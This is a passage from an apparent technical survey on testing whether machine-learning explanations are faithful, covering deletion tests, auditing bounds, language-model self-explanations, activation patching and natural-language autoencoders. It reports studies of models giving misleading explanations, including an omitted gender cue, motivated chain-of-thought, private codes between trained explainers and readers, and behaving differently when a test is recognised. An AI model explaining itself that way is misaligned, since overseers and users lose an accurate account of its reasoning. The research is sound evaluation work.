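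On the two tasks where the researchers could construct good explanations, EST rejected only 1–7% of them. But it can't detect irrelevant material in an explanation. If the explanation already contains everything relevant, changing the rest of the input won't alter the answer, which is why GSAT's whole-sentence explanations passed every time.

### When the altered input is strange

A molecule with half its atoms missing is unlike anything in the training data. A network may change its answer for such a fragment because it relied on the missing atoms, or just because the fragment is strange. Such inputs, which researchers call off-distribution, affect every deletion test. The disruptive pictures that Raman and colleagues found by searching are an extreme case.

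Azzolin and colleagues accept that EST will reject some faithful explanations for this reason. They prefer that error to accepting unfaithful ones, and note that nobody can tell which kind of change has occurred without access to the model or the data distribution. The benchmark can't settle the matter for molecules, because every planted explanation was bad and a rejection counted as correct even if strangeness caused it. The check with good explanations covered only the digits and the coloured nodes.

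*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) takes a stricter position. It treats an importance score as valid only if the original data distribution supports it, because it considers a model's behaviour elsewhere irrelevant. This suits a doctor who wants to know how the network treats ordinary patients, but it would rule out some of the most useful experiments. If every severe knee X-ray in a hospital carries the scanner mark, the only way to find out whether the network uses the severity or the mark is to test it on a severe knee without the mark, an image the hospital never produces.

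An auditor can try to measure how unusual the altered inputs are. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) estimates how probable the altered inputs would be under the original data distribution, and how far their distribution is from the original. The auditor could then discard results from the least probable inputs, though the probability estimates would also need checking.

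Another option is to use only real inputs. Raman and colleagues compare images in which a concept has the same true value but other concepts differ, and measure how much that concept's score varies. But the images differ in many ways at once, so the test can't show which difference changed the score. It also needs data in which the concepts occur in many combinations.

Retraining, as in ROAR, removes the strangeness in a different way, because the new model is trained on inputs with the gaps. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) points out that an explanation describes the information the original model used, which may be only part of the useful information in the data. Suppose narrowing and bone spurs each predict the grade well, and the network uses only narrowing. If the narrowing is hidden and the model retrained, the new model can use the spurs instead.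 Accuracy then hardly falls, so a faithful explanation that names narrowing gets a bad score.

### Auditors who see only predictions and explanations

All of these tests require running the network on inputs of the tester's choice. An applicant rejected by a company's hiring software can't do that, and neither can a group of applicants who pool their results. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate what such a group could find out. Its members have a random sample of cases, each with a decision and an explanation, and check whether the explanations agree with the decisions.

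In this setting, an explanation is a region around the case and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. For example, an explanation might be that the model rejects everyone with under two years' experience and no degree. An explanation counts as bad if its rule is wrong for more than a share γ of the people in its region. The auditor has to estimate what share of the explanations are bad.

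To check a rule, the auditor needs other cases that fall within its region. Let λ, the locality, be the share of the population in the smallest region. If λ is one in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 people contains on average only one person from that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an auditing method that needs, apart from logarithmic factors, about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the margins of error. They also prove that no method can do much better in general. For any auditor, there are a model and an explainer for which a sample much smaller than 1/λ leads to a wrong estimate at least a third of the time.

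Explanations of complex models tend to apply only in very small regions. The paper gives an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the inner and outer spheres to the other. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule over a ball-shaped region either is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the region or covers at most a share 3^(1−d) of the population. That share is less than one in a billion with 20 inputs, and less than one in 10³⁷⁰ with a 784-pixel image.

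The example is artificial, and the framework leaves out some popular explanations, such as those that divide credit among the inputs. It does cover explanations read as a linear formula that holds near the input, which is how SENN's stability penalty treats its weights. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg add that passing their audit would be necessary for trust but not sufficient, since an explanation can match the model nearby and still mislead. They conclude that only an auditor with more access to the model could overcome the problem.

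### Whether explanations make an audit cheaper

An auditor who can choose the inputs is much better off. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who sends inputs to a company and receives a prediction and an explanation for each. The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a feature such as an applicant's sex. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applicants who differ only in that feature and look for a pair that receives different predictions.

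For a linear classifier, one counterfactual explanation is enough to show whether the model uses a feature such as sex. The explanation gives the nearest input x′ that would receive the other answer. The classifier decides by the sign of w·x + b, where w contains the weights, so its boundary is flat and the shortest path to it is parallel to w. The difference x − x′ is therefore proportional to w, and if its entry for sex is zero, the model ignores sex.

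Other explanations help less. An anchor is a box around the input within which the prediction stays the same. Yadav and colleagues show that in the worst case anchors add nothing to what the predictions already reveal, though typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half on one dataset. For decision trees, the explanation is the path from root to leaf, and the number of queries may grow with the number of nodes. In practice, far fewer queries were needed, as these averages for trees of depth 15 show.

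| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

These savings depend on the company answering truthfully. If it answers every query from a model other than the one being audited, the auditor can't detect this. If the predictions are genuine but the explanations may be false, the auditor has to verify the explanations, and the savings can disappear. Suppose the model treats 1% of pairs differently. Random testing needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. By the bound in the paper, it takes about 18,400 samples to estimate how often a single anchor holds, to within one percentage point and with the same confidence. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor who expects lies to ignore the anchors and test the model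 directly.

Auditing an explainer does not generally take less work than auditing the model. Truthful explanations can make a simple model easier to audit, but the auditor has to audit the explainer to find out whether its explanations are truthful. For a neural network, checking one prediction against a known label takes a single run, while EST with 50 variants takes 51. EST needs no labels from a radiologist, though, because it compares the network with itself. When the auditor suspects a specific flaw, the two audits are largely the same. For example, removing the scanner mark from the X-ray shows whether the grade depends on it, and if it does, an explanation that doesn't mention the mark leaves out part of the reason.

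*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes protocols in which a model's owner runs the many evaluations needed to support a statistical claim, and an auditor verifies the claim by repeating far fewer. The claim can concern any property that each case either has or lacks. For example, the owner could claim that at most 5% of a network's explanations fail a fixed set of deletions. The auditor would still need enough access to the network to run some of the deletions.

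## When the explanation is written by a language model

A chatbot that assesses a patient's risk of heart disease can also write a paragraph about how it arrived at the assessment. The same weights produce both, so the explainer is as large and as opaque as the predictor, and premise 1 of the regress argument holds. The paragraph also lacks the connection to the prediction that the designs discussed so far had through a mask, a weighted sum or a layer of scores that an auditor could overwrite. It can include general principles or describe a weighing of evidence, which an auditor can't test by deleting part of the input.

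If a language model gives its answer before its explanation, the explanation cannot have influenced the answer, and the model can fit the explanation to it. If the explanation comes first, as in chain-of-thought reasoning, it can influence the answer because the model processes that text when it produces the answer. But the model still has the whole question available and may ignore what it wrote. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, describe reasoning that interprets the evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that seems to have been decided in advance.

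Training on human-written explanations makes this worse, because it rewards text that people find convincing. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues knew of no solution, but suggested aligning models towards faithfulness as well as human preference. Several groups have since tried this.

### The sentence that reverses the adjectives

Puli and colleagues tested whether a language model's explanations encode the answer. They wrote short reviews of the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives, so that "resplendent" described the film. They asked Llama 3 to predict the reviewer's opinion of the film and select the words that mattered, including every word it had based the selection on.

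Llama 3 selected only "hollow" with the first ending and only "resplendent" with the second. On more than 70% of the reviews, it picked the adjective that described the film but left out the ending, which determined which adjective applied. The ending is a control-flow feature, like the troponin result in the chest-pain example.

Suppose each of the two endings appears in half the reviews, and each adjective is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other. A reader who knows only that the second adjective is "hollow" should assign a probability of 0.75 to a negative opinion, because half the time the other adjective describes the film. If the explainer always selects the adjective that describes the film, selecting "hollow" raises that probability to 1. Llama 3's explanations had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78 on this task, where any score below −0.69 indicates encoding.

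Nobody trained Llama 3 together with a separate predictor that could learn a private code, so that kind of co-adaptation can't be the cause. People also tend to name the adjective when they explain such a judgement, and a model trained on their explanations may do the same. The test used artificial reviews and covered only the five most common selections, but it shows that telling a model to give a complete explanation isn't enough to get one.

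### Predicting the answer to a related question

Free-text explanations need a different test. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover, income and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features. For example, two patients might differ only in age.

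A model answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the benefit as normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%, which means the explanation removed 30% of their errors.

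Explanations helped on average for all 18 models tested, which came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, corresponding to 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The conclusion was the same for chain-of-thought reasoning as for explanations written for users. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

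NSG varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Its explanation had not mentioned the victims' gender, even though gender changed the decision.

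Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model and in 6–9% for most of the larger ones. Some errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. But for Gemma 3 27B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 91.0%, compared with 34.9% for the explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

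### Why predictive value is weaker than faithfulness

Any sensible explanation might have helped the observers, whichever model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The last column below is the second NSG divided by the first.

| Model being predicted | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Share of the gain that remains |
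|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanation did better in every family, and take this as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves. The difference is statistically reliable but small. Explanations from a model with no access to the computation being explained gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. Models trained on similar text probably judge heart disease by similar criteria, so one model's reasons often fit another's behaviour.

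An explanation can also predict well while naming the wrong cause. Suppose a model uses an employee's junior job title to predict that they will leave, but its explanation cites low pay. Junior staff are usually badly paid, so an observer who believes the explanation will correctly guess the model's prediction for most employees. Only a well-paid junior or a badly paid manager would expose the mistake, and a dataset of real employees contains few of either. The explanation from the network that finds the L1 vertebra by the kidneys but prints the radiologist's rule would predict well for the same reason.

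The test can also underrate a faithful explanation, because the explanation adds nothing when the observer could already predict the answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, treat this kind of predictability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language model. It seems better to treat it as evidence about behaviour. A high score shows that the explanation is roughly true of what the model does in nearby cases, but not how the model does it.

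*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, objects more generally to existing faithfulness tests for written explanations. It argues that a single run proves little when outputs vary, and notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate. If so, a model may behave somewhat differently when it explains itself during an audit than when it answers without explaining.

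### Training on one-word explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried to replace human-written explanations with better training targets. They worked with two versions of the language model Tulu-2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on three classification tasks. For each text, they hid one word at a time behind a redaction mark and measured

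influence of a word = probability of the model's answer − probability of the same answer with the word hidden.

The researchers built the target explanations from the word with the greatest influence. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, that word might be "hate". The three styles of target required the model to name the word, rewrite the text with the word hidden, or replace the word so that the classification would change ("I love waking up early").

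They tested the explanations by giving the edited text to the model in a new session. An explanation passed if the model's classification changed. The table shows the pass rates for classifying the sentiment of short social-media posts.

| Style of explanation | 7B, before training | 7B, after | 13B, before training | 13B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
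| Hide the word | 10.2% | 27.1% | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Replace the word | 17.3% | 24.1% | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Training the same models on the correct classifications, without explanations, had no such effect. Explanation training helped on most but not all combinations of task and style. On news topics, for instance, the smaller model's pass rate for naming the word fell from 24.8% to 19.9%.

Some of the improvement carried over to styles the model hadn't practised. A 13B model trained only to name the word also became better at hiding it and at replacing it. This is not very surprising, because all three tests depend on finding a word whose removal or replacement changes the answer. Transfer to other tasks was reliable only for naming words. There, training on sentiment raised the pass rate by 7.2 points on a task about logical relations between sentences and by 4.4 points on news topics. Naming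 was also the only style that improved consistently when the model could choose several words.

Doi and colleagues call their targets "pseudo-faithful" because nobody has the true explanations, and their consistency test can't supply them. If a model classifying "The staff were rude and the room was filthy" relies on both complaints, hiding either one leaves the classification negative, so the accurate answer "rude" fails the test. The classification may also change because a text with a gap in it is unusual, so an irrelevant word can pass. Even the targets constructed for naming a word passed only 34.2% of the time for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger one.

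The method is also somewhat circular, because the researchers hide words both to select the targets and to test the results. A higher pass rate shows that the model has become better at predicting the effect of such edits. That is useful, but the researchers could have learned the same thing by making the edits.

### Learning to report the results of experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used experiments on the model as training data more openly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, they trained models to predict what would happen if someone removed part of the input or changed part of the internal computation.

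In the first task, a multiple-choice question came with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the model had to state whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. In the second, the researchers ran the model on a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" but replaced some of its internal activity with activity recorded on "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict the effect on the next word. The table shows how often explanations of the model Qwen3-8B were exactly right.

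| Explainer | Removing the hint | Replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would. Training greatly improved its predictions, and Qwen3-8B learned to explain its own behavior better than Llama learned to explain Qwen3-8B's. Li and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged access, but they say people must always validate such reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

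Training changes the explainer while the model it describes stays fixed, so a model could learn to describe how it used to behave. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspective Coupling* by training Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour, with an extra loss term that kept its behaviour close to the original. Its behaviour still drifted a little. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. Without the extra term, the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

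Guo and colleagues also replaced internal activity at many points in the network and compared the effect on the answer with the effect on the explanation. The two were strongly correlated (r = 0.89). Some correlation is expected because the prompt for the explanation contains the original question, but the correlation was only 0.53 in the model trained without the extra term. The stronger correlation is better evidence of faithfulness than a correct prediction alone, because it suggests that the answer and the explanation depend on some of the same computation. However, the researchers trained and tested each model on a single narrow task.

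### Gains that shrink outside the training task

Hase and Potts trained models to write more informative reasoning. They added a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and had a second model read the reasoning and predict what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state whether the cue had influenced it. They then trained it on the rewritten version. They aimed only to make the model disclose when it had deferred to the professor, not to stop it from deferring.

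This raised the observer's score by about 35 points on questions with cues, but by only about 2 points on more varied changes to the question, such as asking for the least instead of the most. The training also did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer instead of for it. A model can apparently learn to report one kind of influence without reporting its reasons more fully in general.

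Another approach is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs instead of supplying examples to copy. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model when its explanation mentions a change to the input if and only if that change altered the decision. Without the "only if" condition, a model could do well by mentioning everything. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning helps models generalise across kinds of question about their own behaviour, but does not establish what information they use to answer.

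In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) reward agreement between a model's description of its behaviour and its actual behaviour. In one experiment, a language model learned to simulate 100 biased coins and then had to state each coin's probability of heads. The researchers knew the true probabilities, so they could check the model's self-description against a known answer, which is rarely possible. On coins held out from this training, the match between the stated probability and the model's own tosses improved from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 would be perfect.

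In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote rules for when it would refuse a request. At first these rules made an observer's predictions slightly worse, with an NSG of −0.09. Training the rules to fit the behaviour raised NSG to 0.81. Pres and colleagues also trained the behaviour to fit the rules, which cut the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but NSG fell to −0.29 because the rules remained vague.

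Rewarding agreement also brings back the problem of degenerate explanations. In early attempts, models often converged on the rule "be safe" for every situation. That rule is consistent with almost any response, so it earns the reward but gives the user no information. The researchers prevented this with structured prompts, extra rewards and a jury of language-model judges instructed to reason from different ethical theories. These judges are learned auditors, so premise 4 applies to them, but the NSG test compared the rules with what the model did.

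### Behaviour nobody planted

Most of these experiments use influences that the researchers introduced themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program and said that a function returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. An investigating model edited the prompt and ran each version 30 times. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

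Karvonen and colleagues turned thousands of such investigations into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour. They trained two Qwen models, each on questions about its own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on transcripts from a different source and on the hint task, which was not part of their training. The improvement generalised much more broadly than in the earlier work on cues.

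But after training, the two models did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that had read the same conversation. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, and found that each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' result for much the same pair of models. The results may differ because the tasks were different, since Li and colleagues used one kind of hint and Karvonen and colleagues used varied behaviour. The evidence that models draw on private knowledge of themselves is mixed.

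Training on full written explanations worked less well than training on yes-or-no questions. The explanations helped weak observers predict the model's behaviour but misled strong ones, because they confidently described specific edits and were often wrong about the effects. Observer strength also matters for interpreting the positive results of Mayne and colleagues, who acknowledge that their five observers were not the most capable models available. A stronger observer might learn more from an explanation or have less to gain from it.

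### How much of the pessimism survives

Madsen and colleagues were right about the cause of the problem, and the later studies made progress by replacing human-written explanations with measurements of the model's own behaviour. Researchers can test whether a given edit changes the model's answer, which gives them labels for faithfulness on that narrow question. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that nobody could supply labels for faithfulness, so the problem now has a known solution in at least this case. Premise 2 is weaker for a model trained on these labels, because a low loss on new cases is direct evidence that its answers to such questions are correct.

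The pessimism still seems justified for open-ended explanations. A written explanation may cite any number of influences, and the experiments cover only those someone thought to test. The largest gains came on the kinds of influence used in training, and the attempt to train free-form explanations on varied behaviour gave mixed results.

An auditor can treat a written explanation as a hypothesis and test it by intervention, for example by changing the patient's age if the chatbot cites it. Karvonen and colleagues say a full investigation costs about one to two dollars. But they point out that self-explanations would be most valuable where no such experiment is possible, such as when finding out whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test. Mayne and colleagues add that the models they studied had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and that nobody yet knows how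 well the results would hold for a model that did.

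## Looking inside the explainer

An auditor who has an explainer's weights can record its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an explanation, and can change them during the computation. These mechanistic checks can help show why the explainer produced one explanation rather than another, which input tests often leave unclear. The auditor can test particular claims about the computation without following all of it.

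### Measuring what two branches share

Elton proposed an early check for the lung-cancer networks, in which the diagnosis branch and the attribute branches split from a shared layer. It uses mutual information, which for two quantities X and Y is

MI(X, Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))] = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

Let L₁ to L_N be the numbers in the shared layer, D the diagnosis and A an attribute such as spikiness. Elton's relatedness score is

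R(A) = MI(L₁, D) × MI(L₁, A) + … + MI(L_N, D) × MI(L_N, A).

A number in the shared layer adds to the score only if it carries information about both the diagnosis and the attribute. But carrying information about an output is different from helping to produce it. The table gives mutual information in bits for three invented networks. Each network has two shared numbers, and each number is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

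| Network | R(A) | Do the branches use the same numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| Both branches copy L₁, and L₂ is unrelated noise | 1 | Yes |
| L₂ always equals L₁; the diagnosis copies L₁ and the attribute copies L₂ | 2 | No |
| L₁ and L₂ are independent; both branches output 1 when they differ | 0 | Yes |

The network with separate branches gets the highest score. Its two numbers match for every patient, perhaps because both encode the nodule's size, so each predicts both outputs. But overwriting L₂ would change the attribute and not the diagnosis. In the last network, both branches depend on both numbers, but neither number is informative alone, so the score doesn't reflect this shared dependence.

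Elton warns that the score measures mutual information over the data, not the flow of information through the network. Estimating the probabilities is also difficult. As an alternative, Elton suggests training a separate model to predict the diagnosis from the attributes. If that model is less accurate than the network's own diagnosis branch, the network is probably using something the attributes leave out. Equal accuracy would not prove that the network uses the attributes, because two equally accurate models can work differently.

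### Reading the answer from a selector's activations

What the score lacks is clearer from three conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt from earlier work in philosophy. Activations represent a property, such as "this knee has a bone spur", if they meet all three:

- Information: the activations correlate with the property well enough for someone to predict it from them.
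- Use: removing that information makes the network worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: inserting the information from another input can make the network treat this input as having the property when it doesn't.

Researchers usually test the first condition with a probe, a small model trained to predict the property from the activations. An auditor could probe a selector for the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg suspected that some selectors make a hidden prediction before they choose what to show. If a probe could read the digit from an early layer of an MNIST selector, that would fit their suspicion.

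The probe's success would not establish this, though. A selector that does its intended job of finding the strokes of a 7 also has activations that differ between sevens and other digits. The probe's size matters too. A large enough network can name the digit from the raw pixels, so its success on the selector's activations might show only that the pixels are still recoverable. A linear probe, which just takes a weighted sum of the activations, reduces this problem but still tests only Information, not Use.

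### Swapping the colour count

Activation patching tests the other two conditions by copying activations from one run of a network into another. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, describes the usual procedure. Researchers run the network on a clean input and on an altered one, then rerun the altered input with some activations copied from the clean run. They measure

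effect = (patched score − altered score) / (clean score − altered score),

where each score is the network's support for the clean answer. An effect of 1 means that the copied activations fully restored the clean result, and 0 means that they did nothing.

In the red-and-blue graph network, the extractor may use a green or violet node as a code for the majority colour. Suppose an auditor finds an internal number c that seems to equal the number of red nodes minus the number of blue ones. The auditor keeps the input fixed, using a graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes, and replaces only c.

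| Value of c | Node shown if c controls the choice | Node shown if c has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20, as computed from this graph | Green | Green |
| −20, from a graph with 40 red and 60 blue | Violet | Green |
| 10, from a graph with 55 red and 45 blue | Green | Green |

If the violet node's score were 0.1 before the swap in the second row, 0.7 after it, and 0.9 in the graph that c came from, the effect would be (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. The third row is a control, because if inserting any value from another graph flipped the node, the swap might just be disrupting the extractor.

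Deleting 30 of the red nodes from the graph would also change the answer, but it would change the total number of nodes and the connections too. The swap changes only the count, so it would show that the extractor selected the green node because of a comparison that isn't in the explanation. After the swap, the classifier would receive the violet node and output "more blue" for a graph with more red, so the Misrepresentation condition would also hold.

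A flip alone does not prove that the extractor's explanation is misleading. An extractor that faithfully displayed all the nodes of the majority colour would also need the count, so the same swap would make it display the blue nodes instead of the red. The auditor still has to compare what controls the selection with what the user sees.

A failure to flip is weaker evidence, because the extractor might store a second copy of the count elsewhere. The patch also puts the network in an unusual state, even though its input is ordinary, because a graph with 60 red nodes never produces c = −20 in normal use.

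### Testing a stated algorithm

Causal abstraction extends the swap test from a single number to a whole algorithm that someone claims the network follows. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the auditor matches groups of the network's internal variables to the variables of a simpler model that people can understand. The simpler model is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in one corresponds systematically to changing its counterpart in the other.

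The extractor might compute the difference between the red and blue counts and check its sign, or it might keep the two counts separately and compare them at the end. Both algorithms choose the same node for every graph, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them. Suppose the auditor runs a graph with 60 red and 20 blue nodes, but replaces one internal number with its value from a graph with 30 red and 50 blue. If that number is the difference, it is now −20 and the extractor should return the violet node. If it is the red count, the extractor compares 30 red with the original 20 blue and should still return green. Repeating this over many pairs of graphs measures how often each algorithm matches the extractor's output after a swap.

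Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's.

Researchers have a further test for parts that an account leaves out, such as a backup copy of the count. They disable the same components in the proposed circuit and in the full network, and compare the results:

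incompleteness = |F(circuit without K) − F(network without K)|,

where K is the set of disabled components and F measures performance. If disabling c ruins the proposed circuit but the network carries on, the circuit is missing something. A full search over every K is impractical for a large network, and methods that find circuits automatically generally give only approximate answers.

An explanation that passes some of these tests may not be the only candidate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two teams that explained the same model's behaviour on an algorithmic task. Both explanations appeared valid, but they described incompatible mechanisms.

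### Patching a written explanation

The selector and graph studies that found codes did so using inputs, outputs and retraining, without swapping activations inside the explainer (patching). The few examples of patching applied to an explanation come from language models. One is Guo and colleagues' comparison of internal effects on answers and explanations. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) tried patching earlier, in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, on six versions of the language model Gemma 2, which answered a question and then explained the answer.

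They first replaced some words in each question so that the correct answer changed. Then they restored the original activations, one word position and one layer at a time, and recorded how far each restoration raised the probability of the original answer. They did the same for the words of the explanation. This gave two maps of influence, Cₐ for the answer and Cₑ for the explanation, and their score is

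causal faithfulness = cosine similarity of Cₐ and Cₑ.

The score is high when the same positions and layers matter for both. The table gives results on common-sense questions, multiplied by 100, beside an older score. The older score compares the influence of input words using SHAP, which divides credit for an output among the inputs.

| Model size | Patching: base model | Patching: chat model | SHAP: base model | SHAP: chat model |
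|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 13 | 25 | 62 | 74 |
| 9 billion | 18 | 39 | 35 | 89 |
| 27 billion | 34 | 37 | 40 | 15 |

Yeo and colleagues conclude that the chat models, which were further trained to follow instructions, explain themselves more faithfully than the base models. But the base models received three worked examples in the prompt and the chat models received none, so training is not the only difference between them. The two scores also give sharply different results for the largest chat model, and no one knew how faithful any of the models' explanations actually were.

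Yeo and colleagues have a reason to prefer patching. On a task where replacing a few words reversed the answer, patching gave those words more weight than the rest in nearly 95% of cases. SHAP did so for only 12% of the reversed versions. They attribute SHAP's low score to its use of word combinations that the model has probably never seen. They replaced words instead of adding random noise to the activations because noise left the model almost undecided between the two answers.

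The score still compares only what the answer and its explanation depend on, so a false explanation can score well. Suppose a chatbot's assessment of heart disease depends on the patient's age, but its explanation says "age made no difference". Both outputs could depend on the same activations at the word for age.

### When the inspection tool is also a language model

Patching requires someone to guess what to swap. A tool that described activations in plain words would make those guesses much easier, but such tools are usually learned, so the regress argument applies to them too.

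The natural-language autoencoder is a clear example. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built several at the AI company Anthropic. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). Another, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the vector. Both start as copies of the model under study, and they train together to minimise

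average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

Here the explainer and reader are trained jointly, so they can co-adapt in the same way as a selector and its predictor. The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduced this risk by first training both models on summaries written by another language model, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The finished versions recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

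The descriptions have been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply. They searched the training data and found such examples.

Descriptions can also support a causal test. While the model was partway through a rhyming couplet, the description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In a similar test, changing "reward" to "penalty" affected which numbers the model chose more than adding a random vector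 did.

Individual claims are less reliable. Descriptions of a text about Korean history named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. False claims about the input were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting a single true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a single false one, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. The researchers call the verbalizer "fundamentally a black box" and note that it might infer things the activation does not contain.

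### What the reconstruction score misses

A description can contain a false name and still reconstruct the activation well if the reconstructor ignores the name. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how often this happens. For each specific claim c in a description z, Dingeto changed that claim alone to a false alternative and calculated

grounding of c = score of z − score of z with c changed.

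The score is scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction. A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold.

For a publicly released autoencoder that reads the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the descriptions had an average score of 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded. The 2% is a lower bound because the test has low sensitivity, but other results also suggest poor grounding. Paraphrasing the descriptions barely lowered the score, while masking their content words destroyed it. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general topic. The verbalizer apparently added details that were mostly absent from the activation, and the score did not penalise them.

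A claim can also be grounded and false. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on texts made by filling slots in a template, so the correct description was always known. In all five runs with standard training, the explainer and reconstructor developed a private code in which the reconstructor relied on false statements. One code used a slot whose value had not yet appeared in the text when the activation was recorded, so the statement about that slot could not have described anything stored in the activation.

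Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with an independent one that had never trained on the pair's descriptions, much as Jethani and colleagues had used an independent reader to expose the one-pixel selectors. The share of coded statements that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse.

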